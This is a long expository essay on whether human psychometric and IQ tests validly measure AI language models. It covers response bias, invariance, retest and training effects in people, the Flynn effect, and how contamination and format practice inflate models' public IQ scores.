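Ten of the 56 models were commercial, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, which the researchers tested in spring 2026. Their average bias was about half that of the open models, but still more than twice that of the average human profile. Most of this bias may eventually disappear as models improve, though size alone reduced it little among the open models.

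The same habit can make a bad test look reliable. Psychologists often estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when a test's items correlate strongly. Meyer and colleagues looked at 29 scales and tasks covering personality and risk-taking. On those with few or no reversed items, alpha for the models was 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally count as good to excellent. On balanced ones, it fell below zero. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that 50 models differed mainly along one dimension across 45 questionnaires. A general habit of answering high or low could produce such a dimension without any shared trait.

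Another way to check a test is to see whether it predicts behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and then gave them related tasks:

| Trait | Task |
| --- | --- |
| Sexism | Writing reference letters for men and women |
| Racism | Recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users |
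| Morality | Giving advice on everyday dilemmas |

The questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (0.47). But the scores predicted behaviour poorly. The correlations between score and behaviour were negative for sexism and racism, so models that scored as less prejudiced tended to behave worse in the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled its reference letters for women with words about warmth and generosity. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't.

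Each trait had only one task, and counting stereotyped words is a crude measure of sexism, so the negative correlations may not hold elsewhere. The questionnaire results also depended on the order of the answer options. When Jung and colleagues reversed that order, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism test.

### Studies that find human tests valid for models

Some researchers have reached the opposite conclusion, but they tested for different kinds of validity. In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) used the MMPI, a clinical inventory of 567 true-or-false statements. They told models to answer as particular characters, such as someone with no hope of success, and checked whether the matching scale moved in the right direction. In large chat models, it did 95 to 100 percent of the time. Cronbach's alpha was around 0.8 for most models, similar to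 the figure for people.

This is good evidence that models understand the characters and that the scales register the difference, but it isn't evidence that a model has the trait when nobody has assigned it a character. An actor can play a depressed man convincingly without being depressed. Average scores for models and people differed so much that Vasiliuk and colleagues calculated new norms from 41 language models instead of placing the models on the human scale.

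Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave 13 questions about Amazon's product recommendations to 248 people and 500 times to each of four models. The questions covered how useful the recommendations are, how easy they are to use and whether the respondent intends to keep buying from Amazon. The loadings were similar, ranging from 0.78 to 0.93 for people and 0.86 to 0.94 for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues conclude that the models' answers generally met the criteria for four kinds of validity.

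Two of the four validity checks are weaker than their names suggest. "Predictive validity" here means that answers about usefulness and ease of use predict answers about buying in the same questionnaire. Nobody checked the predictions against actual purchases, and a model doesn't make any. "External validity" required only that usefulness and ease of use both have a positive, statistically significant effect on buying intentions, as they do in people, but the sizes of the effects were quite different. In people, ease of use mattered about three times as much as usefulness (0.65 against 0.22), while in GPT-4o usefulness mattered more (0.46 against 0.30).

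The similar loadings may also come from the procedure. To get varied answers from a model, Li and colleagues started each run with a random answer to a random question, then had the model answer the rest with its earlier answers in view. A model that stayed consistent with the random start would produce high loadings. The study did not formally test for invariance, which is needed to compare scores.

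### The Wechsler scale and the AIQ Benchmark

Ability tests are less vulnerable than personality questionnaires to some problems. A model that always picks the middle option can look well adjusted on a personality questionnaire, but it will fail a vocabulary test. Even when a model answers correctly, though, it may be using a different ability than a person would.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues adapted parts of an earlier edition of the Wechsler scale for six models from 2024. Clinical psychologists scored the answers and converted the scores to the human scale. The researchers left out the subtests that require drawing or handling objects, so the models had no score for processing speed.

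| Model (2024) | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

Apart from Gemini 1.5 Flash's verbal score, all the verbal and memory scores are above the 98th percentile for people. Five of the six perceptual scores are below the 1st percentile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is at the 10th. These models have been superseded, and their scores are little guide to what current ones can do, but the pattern is still useful evidence about the test. GPT-4 Turbo's three scores average 112, which would suggest a fairly bright person but doesn't describe any of the model's abilities. If a person's scores differed by 86 points, a psychologist would suspect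 poor eyesight or a brain injury before drawing any conclusion about general intelligence.

A memory test can measure something different in a language model than in a person. When a psychologist reads out a string of digits, a person has to hold them in mind, and most people lose track after about seven. A language model receives the digits as text that is still in its input when it answers. Its task is closer to copying from a page, so a memory score of 150 is weak evidence of a superb working memory in the human sense.

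Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' own test, the Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) Benchmark, has 428 new multiple-choice items in nine subtests. The hardest items are far beyond human limits, and one memory subtest has strings of up to 1,600 digits. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the six Gemini models they tested, from the oldest to the newest.

| Subtest | Items | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
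| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | 184 | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| Algebra in text | 39 | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Matching a string of digits | 18 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversing digits | 18 | 39 | 89 | 100 |
| Sorting digits | 18 | 61 | 100 | 100 |
| Sorting digits and letters | 18 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Completing visual patterns | 45 | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Algebra in images | 39 | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 49 | 53 | 63 | 80 |

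The odds of a correct answer, adjusted for item difficulty, were about 52 times as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Gemini 1.5 Flash. On an item that the older model had an even chance of solving, the newer one would succeed about 98 percent of the time. OpenAI models up to GPT-5.4 showed similarly uneven progress in visual reasoning.

Two of the benchmark's algebra subtests ask which shapes would balance a scale, given a few other balanced scales. They use the same kind of equations, but one describes the scales in words and the other shows them in pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 24 of the 39 problems in text but only 11 of 39 in images. Since the mathematics was equivalent, most of the difference must come from reading the pictures, so for that model the picture version was largely a test of vision. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 38 of 39 in both formats, so having to read the pictures no longer lowered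 the score.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues interpret the gap between models' performance on text and on images as a sign of a deep architectural bias towards language. Their newest results make that interpretation harder to believe, at least for algebra. Models still do worse at recognising patterns and spotting missing parts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 80 percent even on those tasks.

The researchers also warn against assuming that abilities have the same structure in brains and in models. One of their results supports the warning. They used rarer words to make vocabulary items harder, which should work well for people, but the models scored about as well on rare words as on common ones. However, scores were so close to 100 percent that a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

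### Whether people and models find the same items difficult

If a test works the same way in both groups, the items that are hard for people should also be hard for models. The simplest version of item response theory, the Rasch model, makes this precise. A test taker with ability θ solves an item of difficulty δ with probability

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

Someone with ability θ = 1 has a 73 percent chance of correctly answering an item with difficulty δ = 0 and a 27 percent chance with δ = 2. Under invariance, each item has the same δ for people and models. So a model may be much better or worse than people overall, but it should fail most often on the items that people find hardest.

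Cremieux's matrix puzzles failed this test. Groups of people with different amounts of practice tended to succeed on the same puzzles, but Claude 3 Opus's successes were unrelated to theirs. This was possibly because Claude read descriptions while people looked at pictures, so Cremieux gave the written version to 36 people from an online chat group. Their results resembled the other people's but had a correlation of −0.08 with Claude's. With only 26 puzzles, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.32, so a modest resemblance isn't ruled out.

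Larger and newer comparisons mostly find a weak positive relationship. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared data from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany with results from models, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six of the same tasks. Within each task, correlations between item difficulty for children and for models were mostly positive but small, and slightly higher for larger models. Children did relatively better at addition and models at fractions. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate mentally, and models did better with solid ones, although no model did much better than chance at rotation overall.

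Such differences affect total scores. A mathematics test with more fractions and less addition would raise the models' scores relative to the children's, even if no ability had changed. Results also differ between similar tests. Gemini 3 Flash solved 84 percent of the AIQ Benchmark's visual patterns, yet even the best models in the comparison with children struggled with matrix puzzles made for 5- to 12-year-olds.

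Results on school tests are similar. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared 18 open models with students on reading, US history and economics. Models agreed best with students on reading questions for intermediate learners of English, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.56. On some history questions for fourth graders, the correlations were negative, meaning models were more confident on the questions children found harder. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation between difficulty for models and human measures of difficulty on most of the benchmarks it examined.

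The agreement was clearer for a set of Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), where models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family as the models with a reported IQ of 136, solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had got wrong. This is compatible with invariance, since a strong test taker should solve many hard items. *The Shared Word* found no single feature of these puzzles that explained the result. The model seemed to be better at coming up with candidate words and choosing among them.

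A scale calibrated on people can also show which items behave differently for a model. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) placed a model's simulated answers to 14 questions on a Rasch scale calibrated on people's answers. On 12 questions, the model's answers were more predictable than people's. The other two, both about malware, were 1.8 units harder for the model than for people, relative to the rest. A difference of that size cuts the odds of a positive answer to about a sixth.

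People and models seem to agree somewhat about which items are hard, but much less than different groups of people agree with one another. Full invariance therefore looks unlikely for most of these tests. These studies include no formal invariance test of a current model on an IQ test, so the size of the error in an IQ score like 136 is unknown. It could be small if the model solves nearly everything, or large if the puzzles are easier for models for reasons unrelated to reasoning.

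### What would settle the question

Sühr and colleagues list four open problems that prevent a proper answer. One is what should count as a test taker. When they compared factor loadings, they treated GPT-4 as a population and each run as a member, while Meyer and colleagues treated each model as an individual. Treating each model as an individual seems better for comparisons with human norms, because those norms describe differences between individuals, and repeated runs mainly show how consistent one model is.

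If each model counts as an individual, a representative sample is hard to find because so many models are variants of a few originals. Even with 50 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.68. That is too wide to show that factor loadings are the same in models and people.

Models also change faster than researchers can calibrate tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had perfect scores on three of the AIQ Benchmark's four memory subtests, and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues expect to need new items and norms regularly. The algebra problems show that harder items won't always be enough. Researchers who calibrated the picture version on Gemini 1.5 Pro would have treated it as a test of vision, which would have been wrong for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

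The fourth problem is which traits are worth measuring in models. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The answers of 25 models produced five factors with a reliability of at least 0.93, and the factors reappeared in a second set of runs. But the average correlation between models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings of their behaviour was only 0.09, and the highest was 0.40, for wordiness. Replacing human traits with traits made for AI is therefore not enough, at least if researchers still ask models to describe themselves.

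To show convincingly that a test measures the same ability in models as in people, researchers would first need new, unpublished items and large samples of both people and independent models. The items' loadings, intercepts and order of difficulty would have to be similar in both groups. If only some items differed, researchers could drop them and base the comparison on the rest. Scores would also have to predict success on other tasks that require the same ability.

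Sühr and colleagues favour a strict definition of validity, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores. Psychologists needed about 25 years of experiments to establish that working memory is distinct from short-term memory. AI researchers can work faster because they can experiment on the model itself. Suppose a change that improved a model's reasoning on other tasks also raised its matrix score, while extra exposure to matrix puzzles alone did not raise it. That would be strong evidence that the matrix test measures reasoning in that model.

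## What practice and training do to human test scores

People who take an ability test twice usually do better the second time, even if nobody has taught them anything in between. Psychologists call this the retest effect. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, summarise several meta-analyses of its size. The average gain is 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when the second test is identical to the first, and 0.22 to 0.23 when it is an alternate version with different questions. On the IQ scale, these gains are about 6 and 3 points. A 6-point gain would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 66th, if nobody in the comparison group had practised.

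People score higher when they retake a test even if the questions are new, so remembering the answers can't be the whole explanation. If the new questions differ only on the surface, for instance by using other shapes with the same underlying rule, the gain is often almost as large as on an identical test. Gains are smaller when more time passes between tests but still noticeable after several years. People with high general ability gain more, so retesting widens the gap between strong and weak test takers.

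People's scores on cognitive ability tests stop rising after they have taken a test a few times. Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, combined 122 studies with a total of 153,185 people and found no further gains after the third test. Scores on tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, take slightly longer to level off. Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests*, found a gain of 0.28 standard deviations from the first test to the second, and further gains up to the fourth.

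Deliberate preparation can raise scores more. Sommer and Arendasy report gains of 0.22 to 0.40 standard deviations for practising sample questions and 0.33 to 0.64 for coaching, which adds instruction, feedback and test-taking strategies. The top of the coaching range is almost 10 IQ points. Just explaining the test format makes people less anxious but has a negligible effect on their scores. When the real questions leak, test takers can memorise them, and their scores may then correlate more strongly with long-term memory because the test partly measures recall.

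### Why scores rise on a second attempt

Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling (2019), in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, discuss three possible causes, which have different implications for what the second score means:

- The test taker's ability has increased. The second score is then as valid as the first.
- Something that held the test taker back, such as anxiety or confusion about the instructions, has become weaker. The second score is then more valid than the first.
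- The test taker has picked up skills that work only on this kind of test, such as eliminating wrong options. The second score is then less valid.

A psychologist can't tell from a higher score alone whether practice improved a person's reasoning or only taught them a trick for the test. In the linear model X = α + λξ + ε, suppose again that α = 10, λ = 5 and ξ is general reasoning ability. Someone with ξ = 1 would score 15 on average. If practice raises ξ to 1.4, the expected score becomes 10 + 5 × 1.4 = 17. If practice doesn't change ξ but teaches a trick worth two points, α becomes 12 for this person, and the expected score is also 17. The norm tables would show a gain of 6 IQ points in both cases. To tell them apart, the psychologist would have to give the person a different reasoning test on which the trick doesn't work.

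Hayes and colleagues made a similar point in a 2014 paper, quoted in the online post *What does it take to show intelligence gains?*. A test can validly measure fluid reasoning even though a gain in score doesn't validly measure improvement in fluid reasoning. Scores also depend on motivation and strategy, which may matter little for differences between people but change easily within one person.

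Jendryczko and colleagues tested whether anxiety helps explain practice gains by giving people a matrix test seven times and measuring their anxiety each time. The largest gain came at the second session, when anxiety also began to interfere less with performance. But scores kept rising until the fourth session, and there was evidence of interference only in the first two. Less interference from anxiety may therefore explain part of the first gain, but not the later ones.

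Eye tracking gives more direct evidence of test-specific skill. Fehringer (2023), in *Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking*, tracked the eye movements of 141 people during a test of spatial visualisation. Within each set of equally difficult items, people became more accurate and looked more at the parts of the figures that mattered. They were learning how to solve the items during the test, which was far too short for their spatial ability to have changed much.

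Sommer and Arendasy favour a version of this explanation in which people gradually learn which strategies work on which items. They can learn this only from items easy enough to leave them some spare attention, meaning items they have roughly a 70 percent or better chance of solving. This would explain why more able people gain more, because they find more of the items easy. It also predicts that the difference will disappear on an adaptive test, which picks items that each person has about an even chance of solving, and recent results fit that prediction.

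Sommer and Arendasy report that studies of both retesting and coaching have found that practice improves a narrow ability, such as solving matrices, but not broader ones. Researchers disagree more about whether practice changes what the test measures. Some found that retest scores depend less on the general factor and more on memory, while others found that the test's relationship to the general factor stayed the same.

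### Whether the gains are gains in g

If practice raised general ability, one might expect the largest gains on the subtests that measure it best. The psychologist Arthur Jensen proposed checking this with the method of correlated vectors. A researcher calculates the correlation between g loading and average gain across all the subtests in a battery.

In *Score gains on g-loaded tests*, te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007) correlated subtests' g loadings with their score gains across 64 test-retest studies. After corrections for statistical artefacts, the correlation was −1.00, with the smallest gains on the subtests with the highest g loadings. The researchers concluded that the gains contained no g.

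A perfect negative correlation between subtests' g loadings and their score gains doesn't rule out a gain in g. In an invented example, practice raises everyone's g by 0.3 standard deviations and also teaches some skills specific to each subtest. The gain in g raises each subtest score by 0.3 times that subtest's g loading.

| Subtest | g loading | Gain from g | Gain from specific skill | Total gain |
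| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Arithmetic | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Matrices | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Symbol search | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The correlation between the subtests' g loadings and their total gains is exactly −1, yet about two thirds of the total gain comes from g. The method shows only whether gains rise or fall with the loadings, so a skill that helps most on subtests with low loadings can make the correlation negative even when most of the gain comes from g.

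The psychologists Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee showed that the method of correlated vectors can also miss a strong relationship, because a variable may be closely related to g even when its correlations with the subtests are unrelated to their g loadings. Their conclusions appear in a blog post, *Method of correlated vectors demolished* (Dienekes, 2005). Wicherts (2018) argues in *This (Method) Is (Not) Fine* that the method can give nonsensical results when researchers apply it to single test items. This is less of a problem for the retest studies, which compared whole subtests.

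Retesting probably doesn't raise g. An hour or two of puzzles is unlikely to make someone generally more intelligent, and the gains don't spread to other abilities, which is better evidence than the −1.00 correlation.

### Identical elements

Training lasts longer than a retest, so it has a better chance of improving ability. Around 1900, many educators believed that studying Latin or mathematics strengthened the mind in general. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested a small version of this idea in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. Five people practised marking every word that contained both *e* and *s* until they had improved considerably. Before and after this practice, they also marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and capital As on a sheet of 500 random letters.

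Much of the improvement didn't carry over to the other tasks. People got faster at them more often than they got more accurate. Some of the extra speed probably came from taking the tests twice, since eight people with no training also needed 5 to 14 percent less time on their second attempt. Accuracy improved most clearly for words containing *s* and *p* or *e* and *r*, pairs that each share a letter with the trained pair.

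Another participant spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs. Their time on the task fell from 617 to 431 seconds, and their errors from 22 to 11. But when they marked other parts of speech, their time hardly changed and their errors rose from 15 to 50, perhaps because they had got into the habit of looking for verbs.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only where the two share "identical elements", such as looking for the same letter or moving the eyes across a column of the same width. They had very few participants and called their experiments rough. The theory also doesn't specify what counts as an element. If a general habit such as checking one's work counts, training on one task could help with many others.

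Psychologists now distinguish near transfer (improvement on tasks similar to the trained one) from far transfer (improvement on tasks unlike it). Fransen (2024), in *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, gives the example of juggling. Practice makes someone a better juggler but may not improve their ability to balance on one foot.

### Working-memory training

The best-known modern claim of far transfer came from Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues, who reported in 2008 that training working memory improved fluid reasoning. Their participants practised dual n-back, in which they heard a sequence of letters while watching a square change position on a screen. They responded whenever the current letter or position matched the one n steps earlier, and n increased as they improved. The claim was plausible because working memory correlates strongly with fluid reasoning.

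Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023) summarise the results in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*. Participants who trained for about 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19 days improved more on matrix tests than people without training, and those who trained for longer gained more. However, training improved memory for digit strings but not performance on reading span, another standard test of working memory. If the training raised intelligence by enlarging working memory, reading span should have improved too.

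A bigger problem was that the control group did nothing between the two rounds of tests. Such a group corrects for the retest effect, because its members also take the tests twice, but not for the motivation and expectations of people who have spent weeks on a training programme.

*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (Thompson, Waskom and colleagues, 2013) compared working memory training with equally hard training on a different task. Twenty young adults practised dual n-back for 20 sessions of about 40 minutes, 19 practised following moving objects on a screen, and 19 had no training. Each training group became much better at its own task, and the improvement lasted at least six months. The n-back group's score for telling matches from non-matches rose from 1.09 to 2.60.

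Average scores on a 17-item version of Raven's matrices fell from 13.3 to 13.2 in the n-back group, from 13.6 to 13.3 in the object-tracking group, and from 13.3 to 12.7 in the untrained group. The object-tracking group improved more than the n-back group on a second matrix test, from the Wechsler scale. Before training, people who were better at n-back also tended to score higher on Raven's matrices, with a correlation of 0.50, so two abilities can correlate without training in one improving the other.

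Thompson and colleagues had about 20 people in each group, so they could have missed a small effect. Their participants had an average IQ of about 120, so the result may not apply to everyone. But other replications also failed. Hagemann and colleagues describe one in which 20 days of n-back training improved n-back performance by 44 percent but had no effect on a matrix test. In another, the trained group's scores fell on six of eight tests of fluid reasoning.

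Hagemann and colleagues also report a meta-analysis of 87 studies of working-memory training. Training raised scores by about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks identical or very similar to the trained ones and by about 0.3 on other working-memory tasks. The average effect on verbal and nonverbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic was below 0.1, or less than 1.5 IQ points. People gained less the more a test differed from the training, as Thorndike and Woodworth would have predicted.

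Some researchers dispute that far transfer is close to zero. Jacky Au and colleagues combined studies of n-back training and found an average gain in fluid reasoning of 0.24 standard deviations, or 3.6 IQ points. Critics replied that the gains were smaller in studies whose control groups also did some kind of training. Fransen describes a later analysis by Giovanni Sala and colleagues, who pooled earlier meta-analyses. They found near transfer from working-memory training to other memory tasks but no far transfer to reasoning, processing speed or language. Video games, music lessons and chess had no effect on unrelated abilities either.

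### Schooling

Training on a single task may be too narrow and too short. Thompson and colleagues' participants trained for about 13 hours, while a year of school takes many hundreds of hours and covers many subjects.

Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob's 2018 meta-analysis, *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, covers 42 datasets with more than 600,000 people. They concluded that each extra year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. Children who do well on IQ tests tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling can't show how much education itself raises IQ. They therefore used studies with three designs that deal with this problem in different ways.

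Some studies measured people's intelligence before they went on to different amounts of schooling, and adjusted for the early score. The estimated gain was about 1 IQ point per year of schooling. In studies of law changes that kept some year groups in school longer, it was about 2 points. The rest compared children of nearly the same age who fell on either side of the cutoff date for starting school, so one group had an extra year of schooling. Their estimate was about 5 points, though the children took the tests while still at school, when the lessons were fresh.

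The gain is hard to explain away, since all three designs show it and they have different weaknesses. Researchers disagree about what kind of gain it is. In 2015, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary analysed data on about 1,100 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and a set of different tests at around 70. After adjusting for the score at 11, they compared a model in which education raised g, and through it every subtest, with models in which it raised particular subtests directly. The best-fitting model was one in which education raised particular subtests and had no effect on g.

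This finding comes from only one group of people, all born in 1936, and may not hold for other school systems. If it does, schooling works more like training in many separate skills, several of which IQ tests sample, than like exercise for the whole mind. People still benefit from reading and calculating better, whether or not schooling raises g.

### The rise in scores across generations

Average scores have also risen from one generation to the next, by roughly 3 IQ points a decade in many countries for much of the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it. At that rate, a person with an average score today would get 115 on norms from fifty years ago, which is one reason publishers keep testing new norm groups. Genes can't change that much in so short a time, so the causes must be mostly environmental. They may include longer schooling,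 better nutrition and greater familiarity with tests.

Few psychologists believe that the average person several generations ago was intellectually disabled, as today's norms imply if taken literally, so the question is how much of the rise in scores reflects ability. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, examined five intelligence tests, including Dutch results on the Wechsler scale from 1967 to 1999. If the tests were invariant, measuring the same abilities in the same way in each generation, the rise would reflect a real change in ability.

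Invariance didn't hold. On some subtests, people from different generations with the same underlying ability got different average scores. This could happen if, for example, later generations were more willing to guess on multiple-choice questions, or if a once rare word had become common. At least part of the change in scores therefore came from something other than the abilities the tests were meant to measure. But the bias affected only some subtests, so the result is also compatible with a real increase in ability.

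Te Nijenhuis and van der Flier (2013) also applied the method of correlated vectors to the Flynn effect, in *Is the Flynn effect on g?*. They found a correlation of −0.38 between subtests' g loadings and their gains across generations, much weaker than the −1.00 for retesting. They had only 11 data points from five papers, and the method has the same weaknesses as before. *What is g*, a paper from the Brookings Institution, argues that there is no reason to expect meaningful gains across generations to follow the g loadings. If schools and jobs demand more abstract reasoning than they used to, people may have become better at it without learning more words. Their scores would rise on matrices and stay about the same on vocabulary, which has a higher g loading, but the improvement in reasoning would still be real.

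## What practice on a test does to an AI model's score

Coaching can add almost 10 points to a person's IQ score. Practice could distort an AI model's score far more, because a developer can give the model millions of practice questions before it is tested. "Practice" can mean four things for a model. The test questions themselves may have been in its training data, which AI researchers call contamination. The model may have seen close variants, such as the same puzzle with other shapes. It may have trained on the test's format, for instance on thousands of other matrix puzzles with six answer options. Or it may have learned the skill the test was designed to measure.

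Testers can try to tell these kinds of practice apart by changing the questions. The table shows how well a model should do after each kind.

| What the model practised | Original questions | Surface changes only | New questions, same format | Same skill, other format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The questions themselves | High | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Close variants | High | High | Lower | Lower |
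| The format | High | High | High | Lower |
| The skill | High | High | High | High |

Real results are harder to interpret, because a model may have had some of each kind of practice. A lower score on new questions can also mean that the new questions are harder. To check this, testers need to compare scores on both sets from people or models to whom the old and new questions are equally unfamiliar.

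### The public and offline IQ tests

Most of the IQ scores that news reports give for AI models come from Tracking AI, a site run by Maxim Lott. Lott first showed models matrix puzzles as images, and they failed, though GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread. In the next attempt, described in *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), Lott put all 35 puzzles from Mensa Norway's public test into words, precisely enough for a clever blind person to draw them. GPT-4 took this version twice and averaged 13 correct answers, which converts to an IQ of 85.

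Mensa Norway doesn't give scores below 85. Each puzzle was worth 3 IQ points near that level, so Lott extended the scale downwards at the same rate. Random guessing among six options gets 35/6 = 5.83 puzzles right on average, which gives an IQ of

85 − 3 × (13 − 5.83) = 63.5

A model with an IQ score in the low 60s has therefore shown no ability on the test. At the same rate, 25 correct answers would give an IQ of 121, and a perfect 35 would give about 151. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that OpenAI's o1 got 25 right in September 2024, and the newsletter What's brewing in AI gave its IQ as 120.

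Anyone can find the Mensa puzzles online, so Lott also wrote new questions and kept them off the internet. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* (April 2025) reports 100 offline questions. Each published score averages the model's seven latest runs. CryptoSlate criticised Lott's site for giving no margins of error and too little detail about how it converts answers to IQs.

GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the offline test in July 2026. According to ETtoday, the Sol and Terra versions both reached that score, as did a version that processed the images. Claude Fable 5 scored 130, and GPT-5.6 Luna Max and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 117 and 123. ETtoday describes GPT-5.6 as the first model to score above 130 offline, although Aigazine's *AI models hit 98th percentile* had already reported one at about that level.

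Scores on the public test were higher. Models had passed 140 long before July, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), a Chinese news article. In April, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported a score of 150 for that model, and *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reported 145 for its vision version. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so all of these scores are for an earlier generation of models.

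Lott predicted in 2024 that AI would start to pass 140 in 2026. This was right for the public test but, as of July, slightly early for the offline one. In *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, Jaš (2025) extended the trend in a straight line and projected a public score of 170 by September 2026, which the test can't produce because it has only 35 puzzles worth about 3 points each.

### What the gap between the tests shows

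CryptoSlate's April 2025 article gives both scores for several models:

| Model | Public test | Offline test | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| o1 Pro (puzzles in words) | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| o1 Pro (puzzles as images) | 86 | 97 | −11 |
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |

A model could score higher on the public test than on the offline one because it remembers answers or because the offline questions are harder. *AI took a huge leap in IQ* describes the offline test as equivalent in difficulty, while CryptoSlate calls it harder. If a few hundred people who had seen neither test took both, the difference between their average scores would show how much harder the offline test is.

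The next best evidence comes from comparing models. If Tracking AI uses the same scale for both tests, GPT-4o's offline score of 64 is no better than guessing, yet its public score corresponds to about 16 correct answers out of 35. Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4o by 11 points on the public test and by 33 offline. The offline questions were evidently not too hard for every mid-level model, so puzzles or solutions in GPT-4o's training data probably raised its public score.

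The results for o1 Pro are harder to explain by memorization. When it worked from the images, it scored lower on the public test than on the offline one. It may have learned written solutions that it couldn't connect to the pictures, or the public test's drawings may have been harder to read.

A model's score also depends on which puzzles happen to be on the test. For a model that can solve 70 percent of such puzzles, the standard error on a random set of 35 is up to √(35 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 2.7 puzzles, or about 8 IQ points. Averaging seven runs doesn't remove this error, because every run uses the same puzzles. A difference of 9 or even 15 points for a single model is therefore weak evidence.

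Jaš suspects contamination because older models do better on the public test than offline, and because public scores have risen faster. The second argument is weak because offline scores rose almost as much. Between May 2024 and September 2025, the best public score rose from about 80 to 140 and the best offline score from about 70 to 125. Memorising the Mensa puzzles can't explain the offline rise, because the offline test uses different questions.

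Practice on similar puzzles could explain part of a model's score. Keeping the questions private protects against memorised answers, but matrix puzzles use a small set of rules, so a new puzzle may closely resemble thousands of old ones. According to CryptoSlate, Tracking AI's researchers accept that they can't rule out indirect exposure or familiarity with the format. They also have to send the questions to the developer's servers every time they test a commercial model.

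Other evaluators are moving towards private questions too. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models, gave more weight to private test sets in September to prevent gaming. By late October, it based 60 percent of its index on private tests or unpublished answers. Keeping questions or answers private makes memorisation harder, but developers can still train for the formats.

### Giving every model the same preparation

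Developers have legitimate reasons to include multiple-choice questions and worked mathematics problems in their training data, but some include more than others. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied the effects of this difference in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). Newer models did better on MMLU and GSM8K than older ones pretrained with the same amount of computation. When the researchers fine-tuned more than fifty open models on the same practice material for each benchmark, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

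In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The benchmarks had often ranked the models differently, but the rankings agreed much more closely when every model got the same preparation for each benchmark. Unequal preparation had apparently caused much of the disagreement.

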